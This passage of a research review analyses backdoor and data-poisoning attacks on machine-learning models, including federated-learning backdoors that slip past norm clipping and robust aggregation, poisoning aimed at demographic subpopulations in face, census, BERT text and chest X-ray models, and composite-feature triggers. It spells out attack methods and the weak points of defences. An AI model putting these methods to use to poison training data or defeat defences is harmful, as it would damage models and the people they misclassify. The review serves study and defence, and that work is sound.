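For each feature, the researchers kept three photographs out of the attacker's training data, leaving 27 green cars, 18 cars with racing stripes and 9 cars in front of striped walls. They made 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions of the three photographs and measured how often the model classified them as birds. The attack worked on these unseen cars, but the 1,000 test images show only three scenes. If the true success rate on new green cars were 37%, the attack would still succeed on all three of a set of independent photographs about one time in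 twenty. The result is therefore stronger evidence against pure memorisation than for a success rate near 100%.

### The dispute over limiting updates

Model replacement requires an unusually large update, so an obvious defence is to limit update size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this as part of differential privacy, in which each participant shrinks its update to a fixed maximum size and the server adds random noise to the average. The attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round, though five of the ten sentence backdoors needed updates above the limit. Limits tight enough to stop the attack also made the word predictor much less accurate.

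In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 digits each, and had 30 people train in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read only certain writers' sevens as ones, so the trigger was a style of handwriting. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens.

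Sun and colleagues measured the size of an update by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under norm clipping, the server scales any update whose norm exceeds a limit M down to M. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. With M = 3 and an attacker in every round, clipping largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. With M = 5, clipping alone did not largely stop the backdoor, but clipping with a small amount of added random noise did. They assumed that the attacker knew the limit and trained his model to keep his update within it. Averaging over 30 participants divides his update by about 30, so with M = 3 he can move the joint model by at most 0.1 in a round.

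The attack worked much better with 3.3% of participants compromised, or one attacker per round, than with 0.33%, or one every ten rounds. It became harder as the attacker targeted more writers, from 10 up to 50. Sun and colleagues offered no method for choosing the limit or the noise, and they noted that a better attack might exist within the same limit. Under secure aggregation, the server can't check the size of an individual update unless each phone supplies a cryptographic proof, and they described efficient proofs as an open research problem.

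### Inputs that almost nobody else has

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied with edge-case backdoors. An edge case is an input that a model would normally classify correctly but that is very unlikely to occur in the training or test data. Formally, its probability under the input distribution is above zero but at most some small number p. Inputs with zero probability don't qualify, because a defender can detect them more easily.

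| Task | Edge-case inputs | Target behaviour | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" | 49 photographs, 196 with rotations |
| EMNIST digits | Sevens from 19th- and 20th-century Swedish church records | "One" | 1,000 images |
| ImageNet images | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen class | 33 photographs, 132 after augmentation |
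| Sentiment of tweets | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" | 120 tweets |
| Word prediction | Sentences about Athens | An unfavourable ending | The attacker's own sentences |

For the first four tasks, these tests are far stronger evidence of generalisation than three photographs of cars. The attacker trained on 196 photographs of Southwest planes, and the model also misclassified planes in photographs the attacker had not used.

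Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker only poisons his data and trains as instructed. In the second, he also keeps his local model within a fixed distance of the joint model, so that norm clipping has little to remove. The third adds model replacement, scaled to stay within the limit. They report that the attacks succeed if 0.5% to 1% of participants are malicious. With one attack every ten rounds, the second and third versions succeeded against norm clipping and three rules that replace simple averaging. Clipping only slowed the data-only version, but on CIFAR-10 that version failed against Krum, a rule that keeps the one update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum, which averages several such updates.

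The EMNIST results are the closest comparison between the two sides. Both papers used 3,383 participants, 30 per round, and a backdoor that made the model classify sevens as ones. Wang and colleagues' attack worked even with a clipping limit of 2, which is stricter than the limit of 3 that had sufficed as a defense for Sun and colleagues. The networks and training details differed, but so did honest participants' access to the kind of sevens the attacker used. In Sun and colleagues' 2019 study, they could hold correctly labelled examples from the targeted writers, whereas in the later study only the attacker had digits from Swedish church books. Clipping limits how far the attacker can move the model in one round, but he can still build the backdoor over many rounds if no honest participant has data that would counteract it.

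A further experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave some of the edge-case inputs, with correct labels, to honest participants. The attack became less effective on all five tasks as honest participants held more of these inputs, although it was still fairly strong when they held half. The two papers are therefore compatible. Norm clipping can protect against backdoors on inputs that enough honest participants also have, but it protects much less when only the attacker has them.

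Wang and colleagues also argue that such backdoors are unavoidable in principle. They prove that if an attacker can fool a network on k inputs by altering each by less than ε, then changing the weights of a single layer can make the network misclassify the same inputs unaltered. The change needed is at most ε√k/ρ, where ρ depends on how distinct the examples are at that layer. They also derive a lower bound on the change, which grows as the targeted inputs come closer to ordinary ones, so unusual inputs should need smaller changes. However, the proof assumes that the examples are linearly independent at that layer. This requires the layer to have at least as many input values as there are examples, a demanding condition for a dataset of 50,000 images. The theorem explains why rare inputs make convenient triggers, but it doesn't show that every practical network has this weakness.

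### Honest participants with unusual data

A server that rejects unusual updates will also reject some from honest participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that judging updates by their accuracy would not work on CIFAR-10. In 100 rounds of training without an attacker, 28 of the 100 participants submitted at least one model that was only 10% accurate, which is no better than guessing, because their local data contained an uneven mix of classes.

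Wang and colleagues tested which participants the defences exclude by dividing the photographs of Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest participants. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest ones trained in the same round. In another experiment, one honest participant had 588 extra photographs of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled as airplanes. Krum kept the attacker out but also rejected this participant, and the joint model classified WOW planes poorly. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

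Adding noise to the joint model had a similar drawback. It could suppress the backdoor, but it lowered overall accuracy, and with more noise, accuracy fell further on Southwest planes than on ordinary images. This hardly matters for airline liveries, but the same mechanism could affect people with uncommon handwriting, dress or dialect, whose data federated learning is supposed to include. Rules based on the median reduce accuracy more generally. In a test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues without any attack, such a rule lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

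### Realistic edits against newer defences

Robust aggregation, meaning rules that limit the influence of outlying updates, has developed since then, but researchers have tested it mostly on artificial patches. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, tested it on realistic edits with an attack they call SABLE. Their first task was to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. An image-editing model added black sunglasses to some faces, and the attacker labelled all of these "black hair". Sunglasses had already worked as a trigger in centrally trained face recognition. The second task used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The trigger was a small blue cap just above a stop sign, and the target was a different sign. Drivers are unlikely to see such a cap unless somebody has put it there.

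SABLE's training objective rewards correct answers on the original pictures and the target label on the edited ones. It also pushes the model's representations of the two versions apart and penalises moving the attacker's model far from the joint model, so his update should resemble honest ones. Herath and colleagues compared SABLE with simpler training on the same edited pictures. The table lists the simpler attack's success rate first and SABLE's second.

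| Rule | How the server combines updates | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, VGG-16 | GTSRB, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Averages all of them | 77.2% / 81.3% | 91.6% / 91.7% | 96.6% / 100% |
| Trimmed Mean | Discards the extreme values of each weight, then averages | 80.0% / 86.5% | 84.7% / 83.6% | 97.8% / 99.4% |
| MultiKrum | Averages those closest to the rest | 52.1% / 84.5% | 79.1% / 94.5% | 63.4% / 98.4% |
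| FLAME | Groups similar updates and discards or downweights suspicious ones | 59.3% / 59.8% | 70.3% / 80.2% | 98.8% / 99.4% |
| FilterFL | Looks for a backdoor in what each update adds, and excludes it | 62.1% / 87.8% | 57.6% / 78.1% | 89.8% / 90.0% |

SABLE's advantage was largest under MultiKrum, where staying close to the joint model matters most. FLAME held both attacks to about 60% on one network but had almost no effect on the traffic signs. With ResNet-18, SABLE did slightly better under three of the defences than under plain averaging, but with standard deviations of around 3 to 7 points, this may be chance.

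Under MultiKrum, the attack also lowered clean accuracy compared with training by the honest participants alone, from 87.5% to 79.5% on CelebA with ResNet-18 and from 96.3% to 92.5% on traffic signs. A server with its own test set could detect an eight-point drop, though it would need a clean run for comparison. FilterFL lowered clean accuracy even without an attacker, to 79% on traffic signs, compared with 97% under plain averaging.

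The setup favours the attacker, who controlled two of only eight participants, all of which trained in every round. A consortium of hospitals might look like this, but a phone keyboard would not. Sun and colleagues consider ten million phones a realistic number, so an attacker would have to control 2.5 million of them to have the same share. In a separate test with ten participants, SABLE's success rate rose steadily with the share of malicious participants, reaching 100% under all three rules tested when 40% were malicious. Because the attackers never missed a round, the main results also don't show how quickly the backdoor would fade without them.

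The simpler attack is also a weak comparison. Herath and colleagues modelled it on the 2018 attack but set the scaling factor to 1 so that the defences would not flag it immediately. That removes model replacement, the step that made the original attack work in a single round.

It is also unclear what the success rates measure. The test images showed people and signs that the attacker had not used in training, but the same editing software had added the sunglasses and caps. The model may have learned traces of the editing along with the objects, and no test used photographs of people wearing real sunglasses to check this. The tables also omit how often a clean model labels the edited faces "black hair". A clean model choosing among four hair colours would give some of the faces that label, especially if the test set includes people with black hair.

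## From 2020: poisoning a whole subpopulation

Someone who can only contribute examples to a training set has far less control than a participant in federated learning, but can still try to make the finished model fail on every input with a certain natural feature, such as photographs of people over 60. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) developed a general method for this and tested it on images, film reviews and census records. They reserve the word "backdoor" for attacks that alter the input, but membership of the group works like a semantic trigger, and the target behaviour is any wrong answer.

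### Damage inside and outside the group

The attacker can add examples to the developer's training data but cannot change those already there. He doesn't know the developer's data or the model's weights, but he has his own dataset from the same distribution, enough computing power to train a similar model and, in most of the experiments, knowledge of the network design. These assumptions fit someone who publishes examples online and waits for a developer to collect them.

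The attacker describes the group with a filter function F(x), which equals 1 for members and 0 for all other inputs, like the condition g(x) for green cars. Let D be the clean training set, D_p the added examples and A the training algorithm. Then A(D) is the clean model and A(D ∪ D_p) the poisoned one. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage:

- Target damage = Pr[A(D ∪ D_p)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]
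- Collateral damage = Pr[A(D ∪ D_p)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − Pr[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

Target damage is the rise in the error rate among members of the group, and collateral damage is the rise among all other inputs. A target damage of 30% means the group's error rate rose by 30 percentage points. Because the formula subtracts the clean model's errors, it excludes mistakes that a clean model would make anyway, unlike the success rate of the "Ed Wood" backdoor.

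The attack misclassifies a single input if F picks out only that input, and degrades the whole model if F covers every input. Groups of intermediate size suit an attacker who doesn't know exactly which inputs the model will receive but wants its overall accuracy to stay high. As with the green cars, errors on a small enough group barely lower that accuracy if collateral damage is low.

### Choosing a group by attributes or by clusters

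Jagielski and colleagues define F in two ways. The first, FeatureMatch, uses annotations, such as a person's age and race, and selects every example with the chosen values. They count the green-car attack as an earlier case of FeatureMatch. They also say that nobody tested that attack on held-out green cars, although the 2018 paper reported a test with three photographs.

ClusterMatch needs no annotations:

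1. The attacker trains a network on his own data.
2. He runs his examples through it and records the activations in a late layer, which form the network's internal representation of each example.
3. He compresses each representation to a few numbers (ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments) with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
4. He sorts the results into 100 clusters of nearby points.
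5. He picks one cluster as the target. F(x) = 1 if the representation of x lies closer to the centre of that cluster than to any other centre.

On CIFAR-10, clustering the last layer's activations instead of raw pixels raised the average target damage on the five most damaged clusters from 18.7% to 32.7%. Using 50, 200 or 400 clusters instead of 100 made little difference. The clusters only loosely match categories that people would name, so an attacker who uses ClusterMatch gives up some control over whom he harms. One cluster of faces, for example, contained mostly older white men.

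Clusters also help an attacker who wants a model to misclassify specific inputs. Witches' Brew, an existing attack, caused models to misclassify 13.4% of its 30 targets when they came from one cluster, compared with 7.2% when they were random members of a class.

### Adding mislabelled members

After choosing a group, the attacker takes members of it from his own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. He picks the label with the highest loss. If the developer's data contain m members of the group, an attack with poisoning rate α adds αm examples. Because α is relative to the size of the group, it can exceed 1.

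Suppose the developer has n = 25,000 images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the group has m = 120. With α = 0.5, the attacker adds 60 images, and a third of the group's labels are wrong. With α = 1, the attacker adds 120 and half are wrong, and with α = 2, the attacker adds 240 and two thirds are wrong. The share of wrong labels is α/(1 + α) within the group and αm/(n + αm) in the whole training set. Even at α = 2, wrong labels make up less than 1% of the training set.

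A flexible model lowers its loss by learning the majority label inside the group and the ordinary rule elsewhere. If other kinds of input lie close to the group, the model will misclassify some of them too, so the attacker looks for a group that lies far from other inputs.

The attacker can also adjust the pixels of the added images to make them more harmful. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on UTKFace, a set of face images that their models classified by gender, with ten groups and α = 1. When the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network, plain label flipping caused 8.4% target damage. A quick optimisation method raised this to 15.5% and took about 40 seconds. A slower method, based on estimates of how each training example influences the model's errors, reached 38.6% but took over five hours. When the developer retrained the whole network, the quick method did worse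 than plain flipping and the slow one was impractical.

### The worst group and the ten worst

The main experiments used ClusterMatch with plain label flipping. Besides CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, they covered IMDB film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative, and UCI Adult, census records from which the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows target damage for the worst-hit cluster and the averages for the five and ten worst-hit clusters.

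| Data and model | Clean accuracy | α = 1: worst / worst 5 / worst 10 | α = 2: worst / worst 5 / worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 34.8% / 32.7% / 29.7% | 53.5% / 48.0% / 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers retrained | 86.3% | 73.8% / 61.6% / 51.8% | 74.2% / 62.7% / 51.1% |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer retrained | 84.6% | 22.2% / 13.2% / 12.8% | 55.6% / 33.5% / 29.4% |
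| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers retrained | 96.3% | 50.0% / 38.5% / 32.9% | 45.5% / 43.2% / 40.5% |
| IMDB, BERT, last block retrained | 88.9% | 4.9% / 2.9% / 1.8% | 20.3% / 6.1% / 3.6% |
| IMDB, BERT, all layers retrained | 91.3% | 20.4% / 12.9% / 8.0% | 50.6% / 30.3% / 20.6% |
| UCI Adult, small network | 83.7% | 37.5% / 34.3% / 24.0% | 66.7% / 36.7% / 22.4% |

In the two cases highlighted in the paper's introduction, 126 poisoned images (144 in the results table, which averages over poisoning rates) produced an error of 74% on a CIFAR-10 cluster, and 29 poisoned faces raised the error on a UTKFace cluster by 50 points. Each was the worst cluster in its dataset for a fully retrained network. The ten worst of 100 clusters averaged about 52% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on UTKFace at α = 1, so the damage to a typical cluster must be lower.

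Chance probably inflates the worst cases too, because they are the highest of many noisy measurements. UTKFace had 6,054 test faces, about 60 per cluster on average, and some clusters must have had far fewer. The values 22.2% and 55.6% are two ninths and five ninths, as they would be if the cluster had nine or 18 test faces.

Average collateral damage for the five worst clusters at α = 1 was 1.3% to 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and UCI Adult, at most about 0.5% on IMDB, and 2.9% for the fully retrained network on UTKFace. A developer who knew that a clean model should score 96.3% would probably notice the damage on UTKFace.

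The attack also depends on knowing the network design. When the attacker formed clusters with a ResNet-50 network but the developer trained a VGG-16, average damage to the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters fell from about 62% to 16%. Jagielski and colleagues still consider the attack effective. However, damage stayed at about 16% whether the attacker added half as many examples as the cluster contained or twice as many, which would be surprising if the added examples caused the damage.

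Groups defined by annotations were harder to damage. With α = 2, damage to the five worst FeatureMatch groups averaged 19.5% on UCI Adult and 19.2% on UTKFace, a little over half the ClusterMatch figures. On UCI Adult, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy for people over 60 in a category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces fell from 100% to 60%. The worst FeatureMatch damage on UTKFace was exactly 40% at all three poisoning rates, which again suggests that only a handful of test faces were involved. Still, the UTKFace model receives only pixels, so to fail on one age and ethnic group more than on others, it must have learned to detect those attributes while learning to classify gender.

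### A theorem for learners that decide locally

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no automatic defence can protect certain learning algorithms. In their model, the data consist of k non-overlapping subpopulations, each input has one of two labels, and the learner knows which subpopulation each input belongs to. A locally dependent learner assigns a whole subpopulation the label that gives the fewest errors on the training labels from that subpopulation alone.

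For any training set of n examples, the theorem guarantees an attack with at most n/k added examples after which the learner returns its original classifier with a probability below one half. The proof is short:

1. The k subpopulations share n examples, so the smallest one has at most n/k.
2. The attacker adds a copy of each example in that subpopulation with the opposite label.
3. The subpopulation now has equally many examples with each label. The data would look exactly the same if the original labels had been the false ones, so the learner can't tell which labels to trust.
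4. By assumption, the learner ignores all examples outside the subpopulation, so they can't break the tie.

Strictly speaking, a tie leaves the learner with an even chance, and the attacker needs one more mislabelled example to force the wrong answer.

A second part of the theorem gives a smaller attack when the subpopulations differ in size. A smallest subpopulation with share w of the distribution contributes about wn examples to the training set, and rarely more than twice that. According to the paper, an attack with fewer than 2wn examples therefore works with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). With n = 1,000, k = 5 and w = 0.01, the attacker needs 20 examples instead of 200, with a probability above 99.3%. The usual form of the inequality behind this step has wn/3 in the exponent, which lowers the guarantee to 96.4%, but the argument still holds.

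The assumptions may not hold for neural networks. Images outside a cluster also affect a network's predictions inside it, and real groups overlap. If networks were fully local, accuracy on a group would fall to 0% as soon as wrong labels outnumbered right ones, but no group in the experiments reached 0%, even at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that nearest-neighbour methods and some very large linear models are local, and suggesting that neural networks are too.

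The theorem also covers only defences that work without human help. A developer with a few trustworthy labels from the group could tell whether the group's other labels had been poisoned, but would have to know which groups to check.

### Four filters for poisoned examples

Jagielski and colleagues then tested four existing methods for removing poisoned examples. Two of them, TRIM and SEVER, are designed to protect a model's overall accuracy. TRIM trains a model, discards the examples with the highest loss and trains again on the rest. SEVER discards examples that pull the weights in unusual directions. The researchers gave both methods the exact number of poisoned examples to remove, which a real defender wouldn't know.

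On the four most damaged UTKFace clusters with α = 2, target damage averaged 33% without a defence, 12% with TRIM and 18% with SEVER. These averages are better than the paper's pessimistic conclusion might suggest, but the results varied widely. TRIM reduced the damage from 48% to below zero on one cluster but increased it from 24% to 26% on another. On film reviews, TRIM made no difference when the developer retrained only part of the network and reduced the damage by about 8 points when he retrained all of it.

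A small artificial example shows how TRIM can make the poisoning worse. The data has three groups of 20 points each, and the attacker adds 30 mislabelled points to one group. These outnumber the group's real points, so the model fits them. The group's real points then have the highest loss, so TRIM removes them.

The other two filters were activation clustering and spectral signatures, which had already performed poorly against worn objects in the Chicago study. Jagielski and colleagues tested each on the worst cluster from two datasets.

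| Filter | Data | Poisoned examples found | Training set removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | UTKFace | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 18.8% |
| Spectral signatures | UTKFace | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2% | 29.0% |
| Activation clustering | IMDB | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% | 47.7% |
| Spectral signatures | IMDB | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6% | 51.7% |

On the film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data but only 13.3% of the poisoned examples, slightly fewer than random deletion would be expected to remove. Activation clustering found every poisoned face but also discarded about a quarter of the training set, and losing so many clean faces cancelled most of the benefit. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two filters for medical images, but the triggers it studies are artificial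 and have a fixed appearance.

### Why some groups resist

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) asked why the same attack harms some groups much more than others. They used linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They defined the difficulty of attacking a group as the smallest number of poisoned examples that made the model misclassify at least half the group, divided by the size of the clean training set. Their attack can make up both the features and the labels of the poisoned examples. It starts from a target model, a set of weights that misclassifies the group, and adds examples that push training toward those weights.

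They generated 1,430 artificial datasets with two features each and attacked 12,317 groups in them. When the two classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest group needed poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the figure ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

For each group, Rose and colleagues took the lowest loss of any target model on the clean data and subtracted the clean model's loss on the same data. This difference was a good predictor of how hard the group was to attack, while the group's size and the clean model's accuracy or loss on it were not. If the difference is small, a model can misclassify the group and still do well on everything else, so the remaining examples hardly counteract the poison. A group near the decision boundary can still be hard to attack if correctly classified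 examples surround it, because the boundary can't move past the group without misclassifying those examples too.

Part of this correlation may come from the attack itself, which works toward a target model. If that target has a high loss on clean data, the attack uses more poisoned examples than it needs to. For one group, it took 87 examples with a good target and 647 with a poor one.

The same pattern appeared on the UCI Adult census data, where Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups of low earners defined by up to three attributes, such as sex and occupation. To explain the differences in everyday terms, they compared groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly. Groups tended to be easier to attack when people with the same attributes included a larger share of high earners, but groups with nearly the same share still differed widely. The difficulty was 0.07 for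 women in clerical jobs whose relationship status was "not in family" and 0.02 for those listed as "unmarried", or about 1,100 and 310 poisoned examples for a training set of 15,682.

Developers therefore can't tell from a group's description how vulnerable it is to poisoning. They could compute the loss difference for each group they care about, which requires them to train extra models but doesn't require poisoned data. So far, the evidence that this would work comes only from linear models.

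### Larger models and mid-sized groups

A larger network can bend its decision boundary around one group, which a linear model can't do. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) used 1,626 training runs to test whether this makes larger models easier to poison. The attacker changes labels already in the training set instead of adding examples. In a group of 300 with α = 2, the attacker flips 200 labels and leaves 100 correct, the same two-to-one ratio as before.

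The last two columns show how much more target damage the largest model suffered than the smallest, relative to the smallest model's damage.

| Data | Task | Models | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Predict income | Logistic regression and networks of several sizes | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic internet comments | Four language models of the BERT family | 27% | 45% |
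| CelebA | Predict gender from a celebrity's photograph | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the order of the datasets reflects how easily a model can identify the group. The census records list the attributes that define each group. In CivilComments, a few words usually identify the group, while in CelebA the model has to infer hair colour or age from the image.

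Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. Target damage was low for the smallest groups in every model, averaging 4% in CivilComments and 9% in CelebA. It was high for the largest groups in every model, and at α = 2 the models differed by only one or two points. For one medium-sized group, 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, target damage was 2% in the smallest model, BERT Tiny, and 82% in the larger BERT Medium. For 3,111 toxic comments about Black people, it differed by at most 22 points between models.

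These results only partly fit the impossibility theorem, in which the smallest subpopulation is the easiest to attack. In the experiments, attacks barely affected the smallest groups. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models did not generalise the false labels to the rest of such a group. They also define a looser version of local dependence, in which a learner's predictions for one training example may differ from its predictions for the rest of the subpopulation by up to δ. They hypothesise that δ shrinks as models grow, but their proof covers only δ = 0, and their experiments measured damage rather than δ.

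The trend also has exceptions. At α = 2, the largest language model was at least as accurate as BERT Tiny on 11 of 32 groups. The CelebA comparison covers three networks and nine groups. The largest network has 45 million weights, so the experiments can't show what happens in models with many billions.

Jagielski and colleagues found a similar pattern using a VGG-16 network on UTKFace with α = 1. Target damage for the five worst clusters was 13.2% when the developer retrained about 8,000 weights in the last layer, and 38.5% when the developer retrained all 134 million. The network was the same size in both cases, so the number of weights that training can change may matter more than total size.

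### Age and sex in medical images

Attacks on demographic groups have become a topic of their own. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) separates attacks on fairness from attacks on accuracy and robustness. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that needs no poisoning because it exploits demographic bias already present in a deployed model.

Medical images are a plausible target because they can reveal which demographic group a patient belongs to. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites earlier findings that models can identify a patient's race even from heavily degraded images. An attacker may therefore be able to pick out a group in a dataset that contains no demographic records. Without those records, the developer also has a harder time noticing that the false labels all belong to one group.

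Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried to make a model overlook pneumonia in patients of a chosen age or sex. They used a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays and relabelled some of the group's pneumonia cases as "no finding", varying the share from 5% to 100%. They changed the validation set in the same way, so a developer using it would have checked the model against false labels. The test sets kept their true labels.

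The main measure was the false negative rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model classifies as not having it. Kulkarni and colleagues subtracted the rate for all patients from each group's rate and fitted an S-shaped curve to the difference as r increased. The steepness of the curve, ν, is positive if the group's rate rises more than the overall rate. It was 3.85 for patients under 20, the most vulnerable age group, and 0.94 for those aged 40 to 60, the least vulnerable. The same age groups were the most and least vulnerable in two other network designs.

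ν was 3.91 for women and 3.59 for men, but the other two designs reversed the order. When the attack targeted women, ν for men was −3.91, which Kulkarni and colleagues present as evidence that the attack was highly selective. But with only two groups, one must lie above the overall rate if the other lies below it, so the negative value doesn't show that the attack left men unharmed. The age groups provide a better test, and an attack on patients aged 60 to 80 (ν = 2.54) also harmed those aged 40 to 60 (ν = 1.74).

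The bias from the attack on patients aged 60 to 80 persisted on X-rays from two other, much larger collections, with ν at 2.45 on CheXpert and 2.41 on MIMIC. The attack on patients under 20 did not carry over, which Kulkarni and colleagues attribute to a lack of children in those collections.

They call the attack undetectable, mainly because it did not significantly change the model's overall performance. Checking each group separately can also miss it if the developer uses the wrong measure. AUROC, a common summary score, is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. If the model lowers its scores for all women with pneumonia, most may still rank above healthy women, even though more fall below the threshold for a diagnosis. This fits the results for women, whose false negative rate changed significantly as r rose from 0 to 75%, while their AUROC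 did not.

Before the attack, patients under 20 had a lower false negative rate than average. Their rate was still 4 points below the overall rate at r = 50%, but 5 points above it at r = 75%. The attacker therefore had to falsify more than half of these patients' pneumonia labels to make the model worse for them than for others. A radiologist who re-read a sample of the children's X-rays marked "no finding" would have a good chance of spotting that, though public datasets also contain many honest labelling errors. Kulkarni and colleagues tested no defences.

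In their data, group size had no significant correlation with vulnerability under the measure they chose, but smaller groups were clearly more vulnerable under two alternatives they considered, with rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89. Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups were more vulnerable, and Rose and colleagues found no strong relation. The studies measure different things. Gupta and colleagues poison a fixed share of each group, so a large group receives more false labels in total, whereas Rose and colleagues count how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

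A possible defence is to remove the information that identifies the group. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), researchers tested this by flipping the lung-cancer labels of one sex in a dataset of CT scans. Their models took embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers that a larger model computes from each scan. The researchers measured how unequally a model treats the two sexes with a metric called EOD. As they flipped more labels of male patients, EOD rose to nearly 1 with the original embeddings, but it never exceeded 0.046 with embeddings from which they had removed demographic information.

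A model that can't distinguish men from women can't learn a false rule for men alone. But the false labels remain in the training data and may cause the model to make more mistakes on both sexes. EOD would not reveal this, because it measures only the gap between the sexes. A hospital would also need to compare its model's accuracy for each sex with that of a model trained on clean labels.

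## From 2020: combinations of ordinary features as triggers

A rare trigger such as a green car keeps a backdoor hidden because few ordinary inputs set it off. An attacker can get the same effect from common features if the backdoor requires two of them at once. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, built such backdoors from things the models already recognised. One of their models labelled separate pictures of aeroplanes and cars correctly, but usually labelled a picture that combined the two as "bird".

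Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who has the original training data and either trains the model for a customer or supplies it ready-made. They also tried the attack without the original data, using training pictures reconstructed from a finished model. This worked poorly, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the reconstructed pictures.

### Three kinds of training example

A classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. If a picture shows an aeroplane and a car, the scores for those two labels are usually both high, even though the model was trained to give one label per picture. The attack trains the model to output a third label when both objects appear.

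The attacker makes the training examples with a program called a mixer, which joins two normal inputs. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the object fills most of the frame, so the mixer joins half of one picture to half of another. For larger pictures of faces, it cuts out one person's face and pastes it into the background of another person's picture, varying the size and position. For news texts, it replaces the second half of one text with the second half of another.

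The training set then contains three kinds of example:

- Normal examples are unaltered inputs with their true labels, such as an aeroplane labelled "aeroplane".
- Poisoned examples join one input from each trigger class and carry the target label, such as half an aeroplane and half a car labelled "bird".
- Mixed examples join two inputs from the same class and carry that class's true label, such as halves of two different aeroplanes labelled "aeroplane". The attacker makes them for every class.

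The CIFAR-10 attack used 25,000 normal, 5,000 poisoned and 25,000 mixed examples, and the program drew new ones on each pass through the data.

The model learns from the normal examples that an aeroplane or a car by itself keeps its usual label. Joining two pictures leaves a visible seam, and if only the poisoned examples had one, the model could lower its loss by treating the seam as the trigger. The mixed examples address this by putting seams in all ten classes. They also discourage the model from learning that an aeroplane with a seam is a bird, which would let one trigger feature alone activate the backdoor in any joined picture.

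Lin and colleagues checked this by leaving out the mixed examples. Attack success rose from 80.8% to 98.4%, but ABS, a program that scans models for hidden triggers, found that the model had learned a straight line as its trigger. With the mixed examples included, ABS found no pattern that worked better than those it found on a clean model. This is evidence that the model trained with mixed examples had not simply learned a trace of the editing. That possibility remains open for the pasted motorbikes and the sunglasses added by software in later studies.

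The training set contains no pictures of an aeroplane joined to a ship, so the model is never directly trained not to label such a picture a bird. Lin and colleagues do not separately report how often an aeroplane or a car activates the backdoor when it appears with some third object.

### Signs, faces, topics and umbrellas

They tested the attack on four classification tasks and three object detection tasks. In object detection, a model draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. The detection results are mean average precision scores, which range from 0 to 1 and reflect both how many objects the model finds and how many of its detections are right.

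| Task and data | Combination → target | Poisoning rate | Ordinary performance, clean / backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, CIFAR-10 | Aeroplane + car → bird | 9% | 82.7% / 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Traffic signs, GTSRB | Two signs → a third sign | 2% | 94.5% / 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces, YouTube Face | Two people → a third person | 0.08% | 99.7% / 99.7% | 86.3% |
| News topics, AG's News | World news + sport → business | 9% | 89.7% / 88.5% | 89.2% |
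| Detection, COCO | Three combinations, such as a person under an umbrella → traffic light | 0.7% | 0.568 / 0.567 | 0.721 |
| Detection, VOC | Two combinations, such as a person walking a dog → motorbike | 1.1% | 0.737 / 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Detection, ILSVRC | Two combinations, such as a keyboard and mouse → toaster | 0.2% | 0.646 / 0.632 | 0.536 |

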